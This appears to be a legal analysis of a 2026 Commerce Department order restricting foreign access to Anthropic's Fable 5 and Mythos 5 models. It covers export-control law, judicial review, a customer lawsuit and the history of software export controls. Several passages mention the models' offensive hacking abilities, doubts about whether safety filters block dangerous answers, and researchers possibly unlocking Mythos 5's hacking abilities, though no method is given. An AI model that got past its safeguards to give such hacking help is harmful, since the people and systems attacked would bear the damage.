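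Harvard Law Review finds two faults with applying the outputs theory to the June order. First, Lutnick's letter named the models, not their outputs, and did not identify any controlled item that the outputs would help someone make or use. Second, a dangerous answer that the model has not yet given is at most something the user might obtain, and BIS said that this kind of potential access was not a release.

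Mayer Brown allows that Commerce may only have been trying to address the models' offensive abilities, without claiming authority over AI models in general. But most of what Fable 5 produces is not technology under any definition, so a ban on all foreign use needs a further justification. Rozenshtein suggests the government would have to defend the ban as a precaution, arguing that officials must cut off access altogether if the filters can't reliably stop the dangerous answers. Whether the order was lawful would then depend on how well Anthropic's filters worked, which the two sides dispute.

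Precaution is normal in export control. The military-intelligence rule, for example, lets BIS require a license for an export because it poses an unacceptable risk, but the rule does not make a risky activity an export.

### Published material and open-weight models

The EAR excludes published material, however dangerous, as long as the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further, for instance from a library, at an open conference or on a public website. Weights that anyone may download and share fit that description. BIS could not use a letter like Anthropic's to control them, because the military-intelligence rule covers only items subject to the EAR. The exclusion would less clearly cover weights that a developer lets people download but forbids them to share.

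BIS has narrowed the exclusion before. Some published encryption software remains subject to the EAR, as do files posted online that are ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool to make a firearm or its frame. A file of weights is like those gun files in that people load it into a machine to make the machine do something, rather than read it for information. BIS could try to write a similar exception for the weights of dangerous models, though it would probably face a First Amendment challenge and could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

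The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic had "a plausible out" under this exclusion, which the Review describes as covering widely disseminated software. That seems optimistic, because Anthropic had not published Fable 5 in the ordinary sense. The public could use it, but nobody could obtain the software or pass it on.

The exclusion does put the government in a difficult position, though. To show that there was a release, the government must argue that using Fable 5 gives a person the technology inside it. But Anthropic had already offered the model to the general public, so that argument would make its claim to have published the technology much stronger. The government has an easier answer for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organizations.

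The exclusion also puts much of what a model returns outside the EAR, because those outputs repeat public information. Just Security argues that some outputs won't qualify, because a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published. A company also doesn't publish an answer by sending it to one user.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Months before the June order, the House of Representatives voted to give Commerce the power that Lutnick assumed in his letter it already had. The Remote Access Security Act passed the House by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, a page that tracks the bill. U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would amend ECRA to let Commerce regulate "remote access" alongside exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Remote access means a foreign person's use, through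 a network connection, of an item that is physically somewhere else. The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

That definition would remove most of the doubt about an order like the one in June. It would cover both the engineer in Toronto and a foreign engineer in California who uses a server in Oregon. Commerce would still have to identify an item subject to its jurisdiction, but it could name the weights and treat a customer's use of the model as access to them, without having to show that the provider released anything. The bill would also require Commerce to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations on remote access and their likely effect on the economy, though Commerce would not need the committees' approval.

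Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both see the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't cover remote use. The House vote shows what many members believed, but one chamber's vote in 2026 can't settle the meaning of a statute Congress passed in 2018. Legislators also sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency may already have. The advisory opinions are better evidence because they are Commerce's own reading of its rules.

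The Senate has not passed the bill. The House version is still in the Senate Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. Senator David McCormick introduced a companion bill in December 2025, which went to the same committee, according to wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act*. On December 3, 2026, the committee's chair, Tim Scott, signaled support for a group of bills that would tighten restrictions on chip sales to China. Committee members want to attach those bills to the year-end defense package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The remote-access bill could also pass the Senate as part of that package, but it's unclear whether Scott's support extends to that bill.

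### The November 2026 rule on remote computing

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) restricts remote computing by controlling advanced chips on their way to data centers overseas, so BIS did not have to claim that remote use is an export. In its announcement, BIS said it aimed to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing chip restrictions.

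The license requirement applies when an exporter knows that the data center will supply "significant" computing power to the Chinese and other companies that the rule covers. According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power that BIS uses for chips. BIS counts linked sites together, so operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading the work across them. A foreign data center also needs a license if it later takes on Chinese customers above the threshold, even if it bought the chips for another purpose. Data centers that were already serving such customers when the rule appeared have 90 days to get a license.

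BIS had used a milder version of this method in a January 2026 rule. The rule required applicants for certain chip licenses to show that the buyer would screen its remote users, and to list any users who were in China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent companies were based there.

Legally, these are ordinary export controls, because a chip is a physical item that crosses a border and BIS can attach conditions to how the buyer will use it. The computing power that the data center rents out can still count as a service, as it did in the 2009 opinion. BIS may have chosen this route because it doubted that it could regulate remote use directly, but it may also have considered both routes lawful and preferred the safer one. In the same rule, BIS also made claims about the legal status of earlier remote-access arrangements, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims "contestable."

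The method would not have helped Commerce with Fable 5. When a company runs a model on American servers for customers abroad, it exports no chips, so BIS has no shipment to attach a condition to. The November rule also removed ECCN 4E091, so the control list no longer has an entry for model weights, though BIS could write a new one. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical thresholds for worrying models in 0Y521, a temporary class it uses while deciding how to classify an item. Developers would then know which models BIS wants to control, but a foreign customer would still receive only the model's answers. To treat the customer's use as an export, Commerce would need either a new law from Congress or its own new definition of an export that could survive a court challenge.

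## How a private license letter is issued, challenged and withdrawn

An is-informed letter binds a company as soon as the company receives it, without public notice or a hearing, and the company has to obey the letter while challenging it. Commerce therefore did not have to defend its reading of "export" before the June order took effect.

### From the finding to the license

Several of BIS's end-use rules have a clause that allows such letters, and each clause covers a particular danger. Just Security describes letters about customers who may be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) has another clause about foreign military users. For Anthropic, Lutnick chose section 744.22(b) of the EAR, the clause on foreign military intelligence.

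That clause requires BIS to find an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or one of a few heavily sanctioned countries, such as Iran and North Korea. BIS defines a military-intelligence user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of the armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. A different rule covers these countries' other intelligence agencies. The clause does not require BIS to show the company its evidence. It also does not specify which officer must sign, and since ECRA gives its powers to the Secretary of Commerce, Lutnick could sign the letters to Anthropic himself.

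The requirement applied as soon as Anthropic received the letter. Legion LegalTech, the customer that later sued, said that BIS gave Anthropic around 90 minutes to comply, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, gives the same figure. But Fox Business reported that a 90-minute deadline came in a phone call before the letter. The accounts may describe the same deadline, in which case the letter itself allowed no time at all.

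Because these letters are private, Anthropic's customers learned of the order from the company. Harvard Law Review notes that Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, four days after it arrived. A license application would also have been private, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules require it to withhold the information in applications unless the Secretary or the under secretary approves its release.

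A company that willfully violates the requirement commits a crime. Commerce can also impose a civil penalty for each violation, even if the company didn't know it was breaking the law. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, accepted this in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022). FedEx had paid $500,000 to settle charges over 53 alleged violations. BIS alleged that FedEx's software flagged a recipient only if the name exactly matched the one on the government's list. By the same logic, Anthropic could have been liable for a single German user it mistook for an American. Commerce considers culpability when it sets the penalty and often responds to an honest mistake with a warning, but this isn't guaranteed.

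To get a license, Anthropic had to apply through BIS's online system and cite the letter. BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial. It asks applicants for everything they know about the item's military-intelligence use or user. If Anthropic had applied on behalf of Legion's software developers in Canada, it would presumably have had nothing to report.

The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but Kessler testified that they do not have to approve an is-informed letter (S&P Global (2026)). So the Defense Department, which was in open conflict with Anthropic, did not have to approve the license requirement but would normally have helped review any license application.

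Lutnick ended the restrictions without that review, because he removed the license requirement instead of granting a license. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the requirement was to last until BIS sent another letter revising or rescinding it. The official who imposed it could therefore lift it for reasons he chose, and he had no deadline for deciding.

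### How letters about chips differ

Commerce has sent is-informed letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, mostly about particular customers in China. An exporter that receives such a letter can still sell the same product to everyone else. It knows where each shipment is going, so it can comply by stopping only the shipments to those customers. Nvidia's letter of August 2022 was broader than most and covered whole countries, but Nvidia could still sell the affected chips in the United States and most of the world.

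Just Security adds that these letters often precede public restrictions. Every other chipmaker could learn the limits from the rule that followed Nvidia's letter. Anthropic's letter led instead to private negotiations, and Lutnick withdrew it after the company made commitments whose exact terms are not public. Other developers therefore learned that they could receive a letter, but not what would prompt one.

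### A worldwide order under a rule about named countries

Mayer Brown accepts that the reported hacking abilities of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave Commerce a factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence. But the firm finds no precedent for requiring a license on that basis for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

The government's best argument is that the clause covers diversion, so BIS can require a license even for shipments that are not addressed to the named countries. If a machine sold to a trader in Dubai is likely to end up with the GRU, BIS can require a license for that sale. On this view, any foreign account with an AI company might be a route to Russian intelligence, because a GRU officer could open one from almost anywhere under a false name.

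That argument is too broad. The clause lets BIS require a license for "specific exports," and neither the word "specific" nor the list of countries would limit anything if the possibility of a false name justified a worldwide requirement. The officer could also pose as an American, whom the order did not restrict. A presumption of denial makes sense for an intelligence service, but it makes little sense for a Canadian who writes legal software. The clause would more easily support a license requirement for use from the named countries, or for accounts that the government had reason to suspect.

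### The power over emerging technology

Lutnick's other authority, section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, expressly allows interim controls. Congress gave the example of notifying someone that they need an export license, according to the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site. An is-informed letter is therefore a proper way to use this power, but it is harder to say whether the power covered these two models.

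It applies to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)" of the same section. Subsection (a) sets up an interagency process, led by the President with Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, to identify emerging technologies essential to national security. The process must include a public comment period. The agencies must consider how controls would affect development of the technology in the United States and whether the controls would slow its spread abroad.

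In their June 18 letter, House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process "required by" section 4817(b)(2)(B). The interagency process and the comment period are actually in subsection (a). The paragraph they cited covers how strict a control should be, and requires the Secretary to consider which countries already face export restrictions and who is likely to use the technology. Citing subsection (a) makes the question harder for Commerce, because the power Lutnick used depends on the process set out there.

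Anthropic had released the models only three days before the order, so the public could not have commented on them by name. Commerce could answer that the government had already identified a wider category of AI technology, if that is true. It could also argue that interim controls are meant for technology the process has not yet reached, since waiting for comments would defeat the purpose of an emergency control. That is sensible as policy, but the statute lists interim controls among the ways to control technology that the process has identified.

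Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order did not go through an interagency review and that the law required none. He appears to be right about section 744.22(b), since that clause mentions no other agency. His answer does not address subsection (a), though Commerce may not need to address it if section 744.22(b) alone is enough to support the order.

Section 4817 also forbids the Secretary to use this power on technology described in section 1702(b) of the same title of the US Code, part of the law behind most American sanctions. Section 1702(b) protects trade in "informational materials," a limit that Harvard Law Review says the EAR lack. But Lutnick cited section 4817, so the power he relied on includes that limit. Legion argued in its lawsuit that the protection applied, but nobody has settled whether an AI model or its answers are informational materials.

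### Twelve questions from the House

The June 18 letter came from two Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) gives the full text. The members put twelve questions to Lutnick and asked for a response by June 26. He eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 that day, but no written reply is publicly known. Kessler's testimony, Lutnick's letters and the two sides' accounts partly answer some of the questions.

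| What the members asked | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| 1. Which legal authorities did Commerce use? | Lutnick cited sections 744.22(b) and 4817(b)(1). |
| 2. Did it follow the interagency and notice process for emerging technology? | Kessler said there was no interagency review and no need for one. |
| 3. What facts showed a risk of military-intelligence use? | Commerce has given none. Kessler referred to an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. |
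| 4. Which technical tests supported the finding, and who took part? | Kessler pointed to CAISI. |
| 5. Do other models, including open-weight ones, have the same ability, and did Commerce test them by the same standard? | There is no official answer. Anthropic says weaker models reproduced the results. |
| 6. When and how did officials first raise the concern with the developer? | They telephoned Anthropic on June 12. |
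| 7. Did they first ask for a voluntary pause and share their evidence? | They asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic says the evidence was only verbal. |
| 8. What would lead Commerce to rescind the requirement? | It published no criteria. Lutnick's final letter lists three commitments by Anthropic. |
| 9. What would restore public access, and when? | It published no criteria or timetable. Fable 5 returned on July 1. |
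| 10. What are the criteria and timetable for a license? | Section 744.22 sets a presumption of denial. |
| 11. Who decides whether access can return? | Lutnick signed the letters that restored it. |
| 12. Will other developers get such letters, and will Commerce write a general rule? | Kessler expects the government to develop more rules on frontier models. |

The fifth and eighth questions matter most to other developers. A company needs an answer to the fifth to tell whether its own model has the ability that worried the government, and an answer to the eighth to prepare the safeguards that would get an order lifted.

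### What a court can review

A company that thinks a federal agency has acted unreasonably would normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets judges set aside arbitrary decisions. The APA also makes agencies take public comments before they issue most rules. Congress exempted Commerce's work under ECRA from both provisions, according to the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure*. The same section requires the President to notify two congressional committees before amending the EAR and to explain why. But a letter to one company doesn't amend the EAR, so officials can send it without telling Congress.

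The remaining claim under the statute is that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal power. FedEx made this claim when it sued in 2019. It said that it could not realistically check some 15 million packages a day for controlled goods, and that ECRA did not let Commerce punish a carrier for violations the carrier knew nothing about. Commerce replied, among other things, that the courts had no jurisdiction over the claim. In *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia disagreed, because Congress had excluded review under the APA without excluding all review, but he still dismissed the case.

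FedEx appealed only the *ultra vires* ruling and lost again in July 2022. The D.C. Circuit held that a challenger must show the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory." An ordinary mistake in interpreting the statute isn't enough. The court called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass" and said courts owe the government further deference on national security. The Supreme Court described this kind of review as equally narrow in June 2025, in a case about the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

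Eleven days after its FedEx ruling, the D.C. Circuit decided *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), which bears even more closely on AI models. Commerce had put a spinning mill in Xinjiang on the Entity List over forced labor. The mill argued that ECRA's section on the list mentions threats such as weapons and terrorism, but not human rights. The court answered that the section did not forbid the listing, and that ECRA also lets the Secretary take "any other action" necessary to carry out the statute unless another law prohibits it.

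Commerce could use the same reasoning to defend the June order. Section 4817 provides for controls on technology that the interagency process has identified, but it doesn't expressly bar Commerce from controlling other technology. A judge could accept that Commerce skipped the process and still find no clear prohibition.

The strongest objection to the order is that using a model remotely is not an export, but a challenge on that ground would also be hard to win. The objection rests largely on BIS's own definition of "release" and its advisory opinions, and the D.C. Circuit doubted that an agency's violation of its own regulations can support an *ultra vires* claim at all. Citing the pending Remote Access Security Act would not help much. When the mill cited a bill that would have added human rights to the relevant section, the court refused to treat an unenacted bill as evidence of what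 existing law forbids.

The ban on controlling informational materials fits the test better, since Congress wrote that the Secretary "may not" do it. A challenger would still have to persuade a judge that an AI model is informational material. Even then, the ban limits only controls under section 4817, and Commerce could rely on section 744.22(b) instead.

### Due process and free speech

A company can still claim that an order is unconstitutional, despite the APA exemption Congress created. Judge Bates considered FedEx's due process claim in full, but he required only a rational connection between the rules and a legitimate government purpose, which he easily found. An order meant to keep hacking tools from foreign intelligence services would probably pass the same test, so a claim that the June order was simply too harsh would be weak.

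A procedural claim would have better prospects. FedEx had objected to the burden of general rules, whereas Anthropic lost the use of two products overnight through an order aimed at it alone, without seeing the government's evidence or getting a hearing. The government would reply that in an emergency it may act first and hear the company later. That could justify the first few days, but it would be less convincing if weeks passed without a hearing, and the letter promised none. Anthropic would also have to show that the Constitution protects its interest in offering the models. A customer such as Legion might find that harder, because it lost access only through its supplier.

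Anthropic might argue on free-speech grounds that a model, or the text it produces, is the company's own expression, and a customer might claim a right to receive that text. The government would answer that it was restricting a tool because of what the tool can do, regardless of any ideas it conveys. That answer is strong for code that breaks into a computer, but the order also cut off legal drafting and translation, for which it is weak. When speech is involved, judges also distrust license requirements that let officials decide without standards or deadlines. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein raised this objection with some success in the 1990s. If a court treated the use of a model as speech, the lack of criteria in Lutnick's letter would be a serious legal weakness.

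### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Legion, a San Jose company that makes software lawyers use to draft documents and manage cases, had a contract to use Fable 5 and was building the model into its product. Its development team includes Canadians who work from Canada, so the order would have denied them the model even if Anthropic had kept it running for Americans. Legion sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential," according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction against enforcement in the meantime.

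Anthropic was not a party to the lawsuit, and when reporters asked about it, the company pointed them to a statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership." Legion therefore had to show that the government, not its supplier Anthropic, had caused its loss. Legion wrote in the complaint that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had only obeyed under threat of penalties.

Legion alleged that the order exceeded ECRA, the APA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the sanctions law that protects informational materials, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also argued that no control list entry covered access to a model in the cloud. The APA claim faced the exemption that had stopped FedEx from using the APA. The control list argument was no stronger, because section 744.22(b) applies to items that no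 entry describes. Legion's best chance was probably to show that Commerce had no power over remote use at all, but it would have had to do so under the test that FedEx failed.

The court never ruled on any of this. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once access had returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers, who said the case was "never just about Legion" and that every company building on American AI faces the same threat. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm's criticism of the June 30 letter comes from an interested party.

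Legion could have tried to continue the case. Courts sometimes hear disputes over short-lived orders that are likely to recur, and Lutnick had kept the power to impose this one again. But a small company that has its software back has little reason to keep paying for a constitutional test case. For the same reason, courts are unlikely to rule on any order that Commerce lifts within a few weeks.

### Whether an emergency justifies the procedure

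The case for speed is good. If the Amazon researchers had found a way to open all of Mythos 5's hacking abilities to the public, a rule that took months to write would have been useless. The letter got both models offline the same night, after a voluntary request had failed. Just Security observes that unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules for AI, Commerce may have no option but private, one-off orders.

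Secrecy is harder to defend here. A private letter about chips can avoid alerting a suspect buyer, but an order that switches off a product used by hundreds of millions of people is public within hours. The evidence, however, stayed secret. There may be good reason to keep a jailbreak technique or an intelligence source from the public, but that doesn't explain withholding details from the company that has to repair the flaw. Anthropic did have a report it believed was the basis of the order, so it could at least start work on a repair.

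Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy in private letters to individual companies instead of writing public rules that apply to everyone. Rozenshtein calls the June order a "standardless export letter." He points out that Amodei had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, as long as the law protected companies from favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

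Commerce could have acted just as fast under stricter limits. An order can bind a company at once and still expire after two or three weeks unless officials renew it and give their reasons. Officials can also hold a hearing a few days after the shutdown, behind closed doors if the evidence is classified. Without such limits, a small developer that received the same letter could wait far longer than the 18 days Anthropic did, because the letter set no date by which Commerce had to reconsider. Commerce might say that its talks with Anthropic served the same purpose and got the order lifted, but Anthropic had the standing to get its co-founder a meeting with the Secretary of Commerce, and dozens of security experts were campaigning on its behalf.

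## What happened when software was controlled by published rule

Gregory Meeks and other critics of the June letter wanted public rules that apply to everyone. The US government has tried this with several kinds of software since the 1990s. Once it publishes a rule, any company can look up whether its product needs a license, and sometimes companies can object before the rule takes effect. But these rules are hard to write, because officials have to define the dangerous software in words or numbers that outsiders can apply. Their definitions have often covered harmless work or gone out of date within a few years.

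### Encryption and the length of a key

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the State Department kept it on the Munitions List alongside weapons, because foreign armies and terrorists could use it to hide messages that American intelligence agencies wanted to read.

The rules sorted many products by the length of their keys. A key is a string of bits (ones and zeros), and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, and 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys. A computer that tries a billion keys a second could try all the 40-bit keys in 18 minutes, but would need more than two years for the 56-bit ones. Key length was therefore a good measure of how hard a message would be to read, which was what worried the government.

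In December 1996 President Clinton moved nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) kept only products designed or adapted for military use on the Munitions List. Commerce's Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, let companies export products with 56-bit keys without individual licenses if they promised to build or market "recoverable" encryption, which has a built-in way to retrieve the original text. According to AI Analytics' summary of the rule, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List*, they also had to help build the international system this would require. Anthropic also made promises before Lutnick withdrew the company's license requirement, but in 1996 every exporter could read the terms.

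The Commerce Department also widened the meaning of "export" for encryption software. Posting a program on a website counted as an export unless the owner took steps to keep people abroad from downloading it. Exporting source code required a license if it was on a floppy disk but not if it was printed.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, ran into these rules when he wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In June 1997 he asked Commerce how it classified them. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), Commerce replied about three weeks later that four of his five programs were controlled. He could export the first chapter of his textbook on paper, but would need a license for an electronic copy if it contained the controlled software. The distinction was odd, but Junger knew what required a license, and he went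 to court without first applying for one.

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the State Department's definition of controlled software. It covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short code that nobody can feasibly turn back. Bernstein thought this absurd because a programmer could easily build an encryption system out of a hash function, and he wrote a short program called Snuffle to demonstrate it. In June 1992 he sent the code and papers explaining it to the department, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Officials replied that he needed a license even for his academic paper, and they didn't withdraw that requirement until 1995, after he had sued.

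In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one for Bernstein, who was by then challenging the Commerce Department's rules. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as economists use graphs, so the license requirement was a prior restraint, meaning that people had to get permission before they spoke. The judges objected most to the discretion it gave officials. Commerce could refuse a license whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and the rules gave no further guidance. Officials had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the President, who had no deadline, and no court could review the result.

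The judges also cited a 1996 National Research Council report in which software vendors said they had good reason to keep complaints about the process to themselves, because they were "at the mercy of the export control regulators." Although the rules were published, vendors still depended on the goodwill of the officials who applied them.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion later in 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent. In Junger's case, the Sixth Circuit also held that source code is protected speech, but it gave the government more freedom to regulate it. Officials may restrict code because of what it does if they show that the harm is real and that the restriction directly reduces it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether they had shown this, because Commerce had just rewritten its rules. Neither court decided how the First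 Amendment applies to object code, which model weights resemble more than they resemble source code.

In January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* let companies export encryption with keys of any length to private customers almost anywhere, after a technical review. If the Commerce Department did not respond to a complete request within 30 days, the company could start selling to those customers. Companies could also sell widely available retail products to foreign governments. Anyone who published open-source encryption code only had to email its web address to the department. American companies could share encryption technology with their foreign employees in the United States without any review, which Anthropic could not do with its models in June 2026.

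Key length still decided how much paperwork some products needed, but Commerce now relied mainly on who the customer was, and still required individual licenses for most sales to governments. The old limit measured the right thing but failed because banks, hospitals and online shops needed strong encryption for the same reason armies did. Commerce had already made exceptions for each of them before it gave up the general limit. Foreign availability also mattered, because exporters worried that the European Union would let its own companies sell encryption freely. The Bureau of Export Administration promised to act if that put Americans at a disadvantage.

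### Intrusion software and the people who repair it

The next attempt concerned hacking tools, so it comes closest to what worried officials about Fable 5. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that agree on common export control lists, added controls related to "intrusion software," roughly meaning software designed to get past a computer's defenses and then take data from it or make it run someone else's instructions. The controls covered the systems used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

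This definition depended on what a product was designed to do, rather than on a number like a key length, and people who defend computers design products that do the same things as attackers' products. A company that tests a bank's security breaks in, with the bank's permission, to find the weak points. A researcher who discovers a flaw often writes code that exploits it, to prove the flaw is real.

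BIS proposed its version in May 2015, in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). BIS acknowledged that the entries covered products for testing network security and companies' unpublished research on vulnerabilities. Exporters would need a license for every country except Canada. BIS would by default deny licenses for tools with "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws the software's maker doesn't know about, and it could ask applicants for source code. It planned to soften the effect by issuing broad licenses, but admitted that it did not know the rule's impact. It asked companies to estimate how many more licenses they would need, including for their own foreign employees.

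Under this proposal, an American researcher who found a flaw in a German company's software might have needed a license to send the company a working demonstration. She could have posted the same demonstration online, where criminals could read it, without a license, because published technology is outside the EAR. The proposal would therefore have made it harder to disclose a flaw responsibly to the company than to publish it.

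BIS received almost 300 comments on its proposal. The Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) groups them into three objections. Many commenters wrote that the entries were too broad and described the technology inaccurately. Many also thought that the licensing burden on legitimate security work was heavy and unnecessary, and that controlling technology for developing intrusion software could "cripple" research. BIS never adopted the proposal. Instead, the United States went back to the other Wassenaar countries in 2016 and 2017 and persuaded them to change the text. The new text specified tools for "command and control" and excluded both ordinary software updates and technology that people exchange to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack.

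BIS put the narrower version into American law in October 2021, with an exception that lets companies export these tools to most countries without a license. The exception does not cover heavily sanctioned countries, and it restricts sales to many governments and to most private customers in countries such as China. It also doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without the owner's permission. This condition comes close to distinguishing security testers from intruders, who may use identical software.

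BIS expected the rule to have a minimal impact. The law firm DLA Piper was less sure in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), because the exception is "highly fact-specific" and so of limited use. For example, a sale to a government agency in Israel or Taiwan qualifies only in some circumstances. Perhaps few companies need a license, but a company may have to pay a lawyer to find out whether it does.

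BIS delayed the rule once more, to March 7, 2022, according to Mohawk Global's *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March* (2022). A working American control thus came more than eight years after the Wassenaar entry. The public process was slow, but it prevented a serious mistake, because officials heard from the people who repair software and changed the rule before it bound them. Lutnick's letter of June 2026 made no exception for reporting or repairing vulnerabilities, although Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners for that work.

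### A temporary entry for image-analysis software

BIS can write a public rule much faster than that. In 2012 it created a temporary class, 0Y521, for items that deserve control but fit no existing entry. The Y is replaced by a letter for the type of item, so software goes into 0D521 and technology into 0E521. To add an item, Commerce needs the agreement of the Defense and State departments, and must find either that the item may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or that foreign policy justifies the control.

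An entry in this class lasts one year. BIS may extend it twice, for a year each time, if the United States has proposed the same control to the relevant international group. Any further extension requires the under secretary who heads BIS to decide that it is in the national interest. If the entry expires before BIS moves the item to a permanent entry, the item falls into EAR99, the residual class for items that seldom need a license.

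On January 6, 2020, BIS used this class for a type of AI software that analyzes satellite and aerial images. BIS's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a license to export the software to any country except Canada. The rule took effect the same day, and the public could comment only afterwards. Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020) notes that no other country had agreed to the control and that it did not come from ECRA's interagency process for emerging technologies.

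The entry covered software for training a deep convolutional neural network, a kind of AI model that recognizes objects in pictures. The software had to do four things:

- let a user mark examples of an object, such as a vehicle, through a graphical interface;
- adjust the examples for scale, color and rotation, so that the same truck looks alike from different angles;
- train the network on those examples;
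- use the trained network to find the object in other images.

The entry covered only products that had all of these features. An otherwise identical program controlled by typed commands would apparently have needed no license, although an intelligence agency could have used it just as well to find missile launchers. BIS had described a particular product so closely that a competitor could avoid the control with a small change.

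Other companies worried instead that the rule might cover too much. *Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software May Have Unintended Consequences*, from the professional optics society SPIE, points out that BIS left several key terms undefined, including "geospatial imagery." A broad reading could cover images that cars collect to make road maps. SPIE thought BIS probably meant only images from the air, but worried that a later official could read the words differently. It also saw evidence that countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement might already have better software than the entry described.

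The United States proposed the control to the Wassenaar countries within the first year. But the countries did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2021 they had too little time to discuss the proposal, according to BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). BIS extended the control in January 2021 and January 2022. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Again Renews Temporary Export Control Classification on AI Software* (2022) reported at the second extension that BIS was preparing to make the control permanent.

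That evidently did not happen. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still includes the entry, but it lists January 6, 2023, as the date the software would become EAR99 and shows no later amendment. CustomsMobile's June 2026 copy of *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* is the same. The table also still includes an epoxy for hiding components from X-rays, whose date passed in 2016, so BIS seems to leave expired entries in place. An exporter who overlooks the date column could easily conclude that the software still needs a license.

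### Model weights and the 10^26 threshold

BIS returned to a numerical limit in January 2025 with entry 4E091, its control on closed model weights. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*, the entry applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, or elementary calculations.

A compute threshold has a practical advantage over a test of dangerous abilities because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. In its *AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS also told companies that rent out computing power to treat it as a warning sign if a customer headquartered in certain foreign countries wanted help training a model above the threshold.

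The problem with a fixed threshold is that researchers find better training methods and data, so a new model can match an old one with fewer operations. The table shows four hypothetical closed models under a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, assuming for illustration that the number of operations needed for any given ability halves every year.

| Model | Year trained | Operations used | Operations needed in year 0 for the same ability | License required? |
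|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | Yes |
| B | 0 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| C | 2 | 0.75 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | No |
| D | 3 | 0.9 × 10^26 | 7.2 × 10^26 | No |

Model C is as capable as model A but needs no license, because its developer trained it two years later. Worse, model D would have taken six times as many operations as B to train in year 0, yet only B is controlled, even though it is outdated by then.

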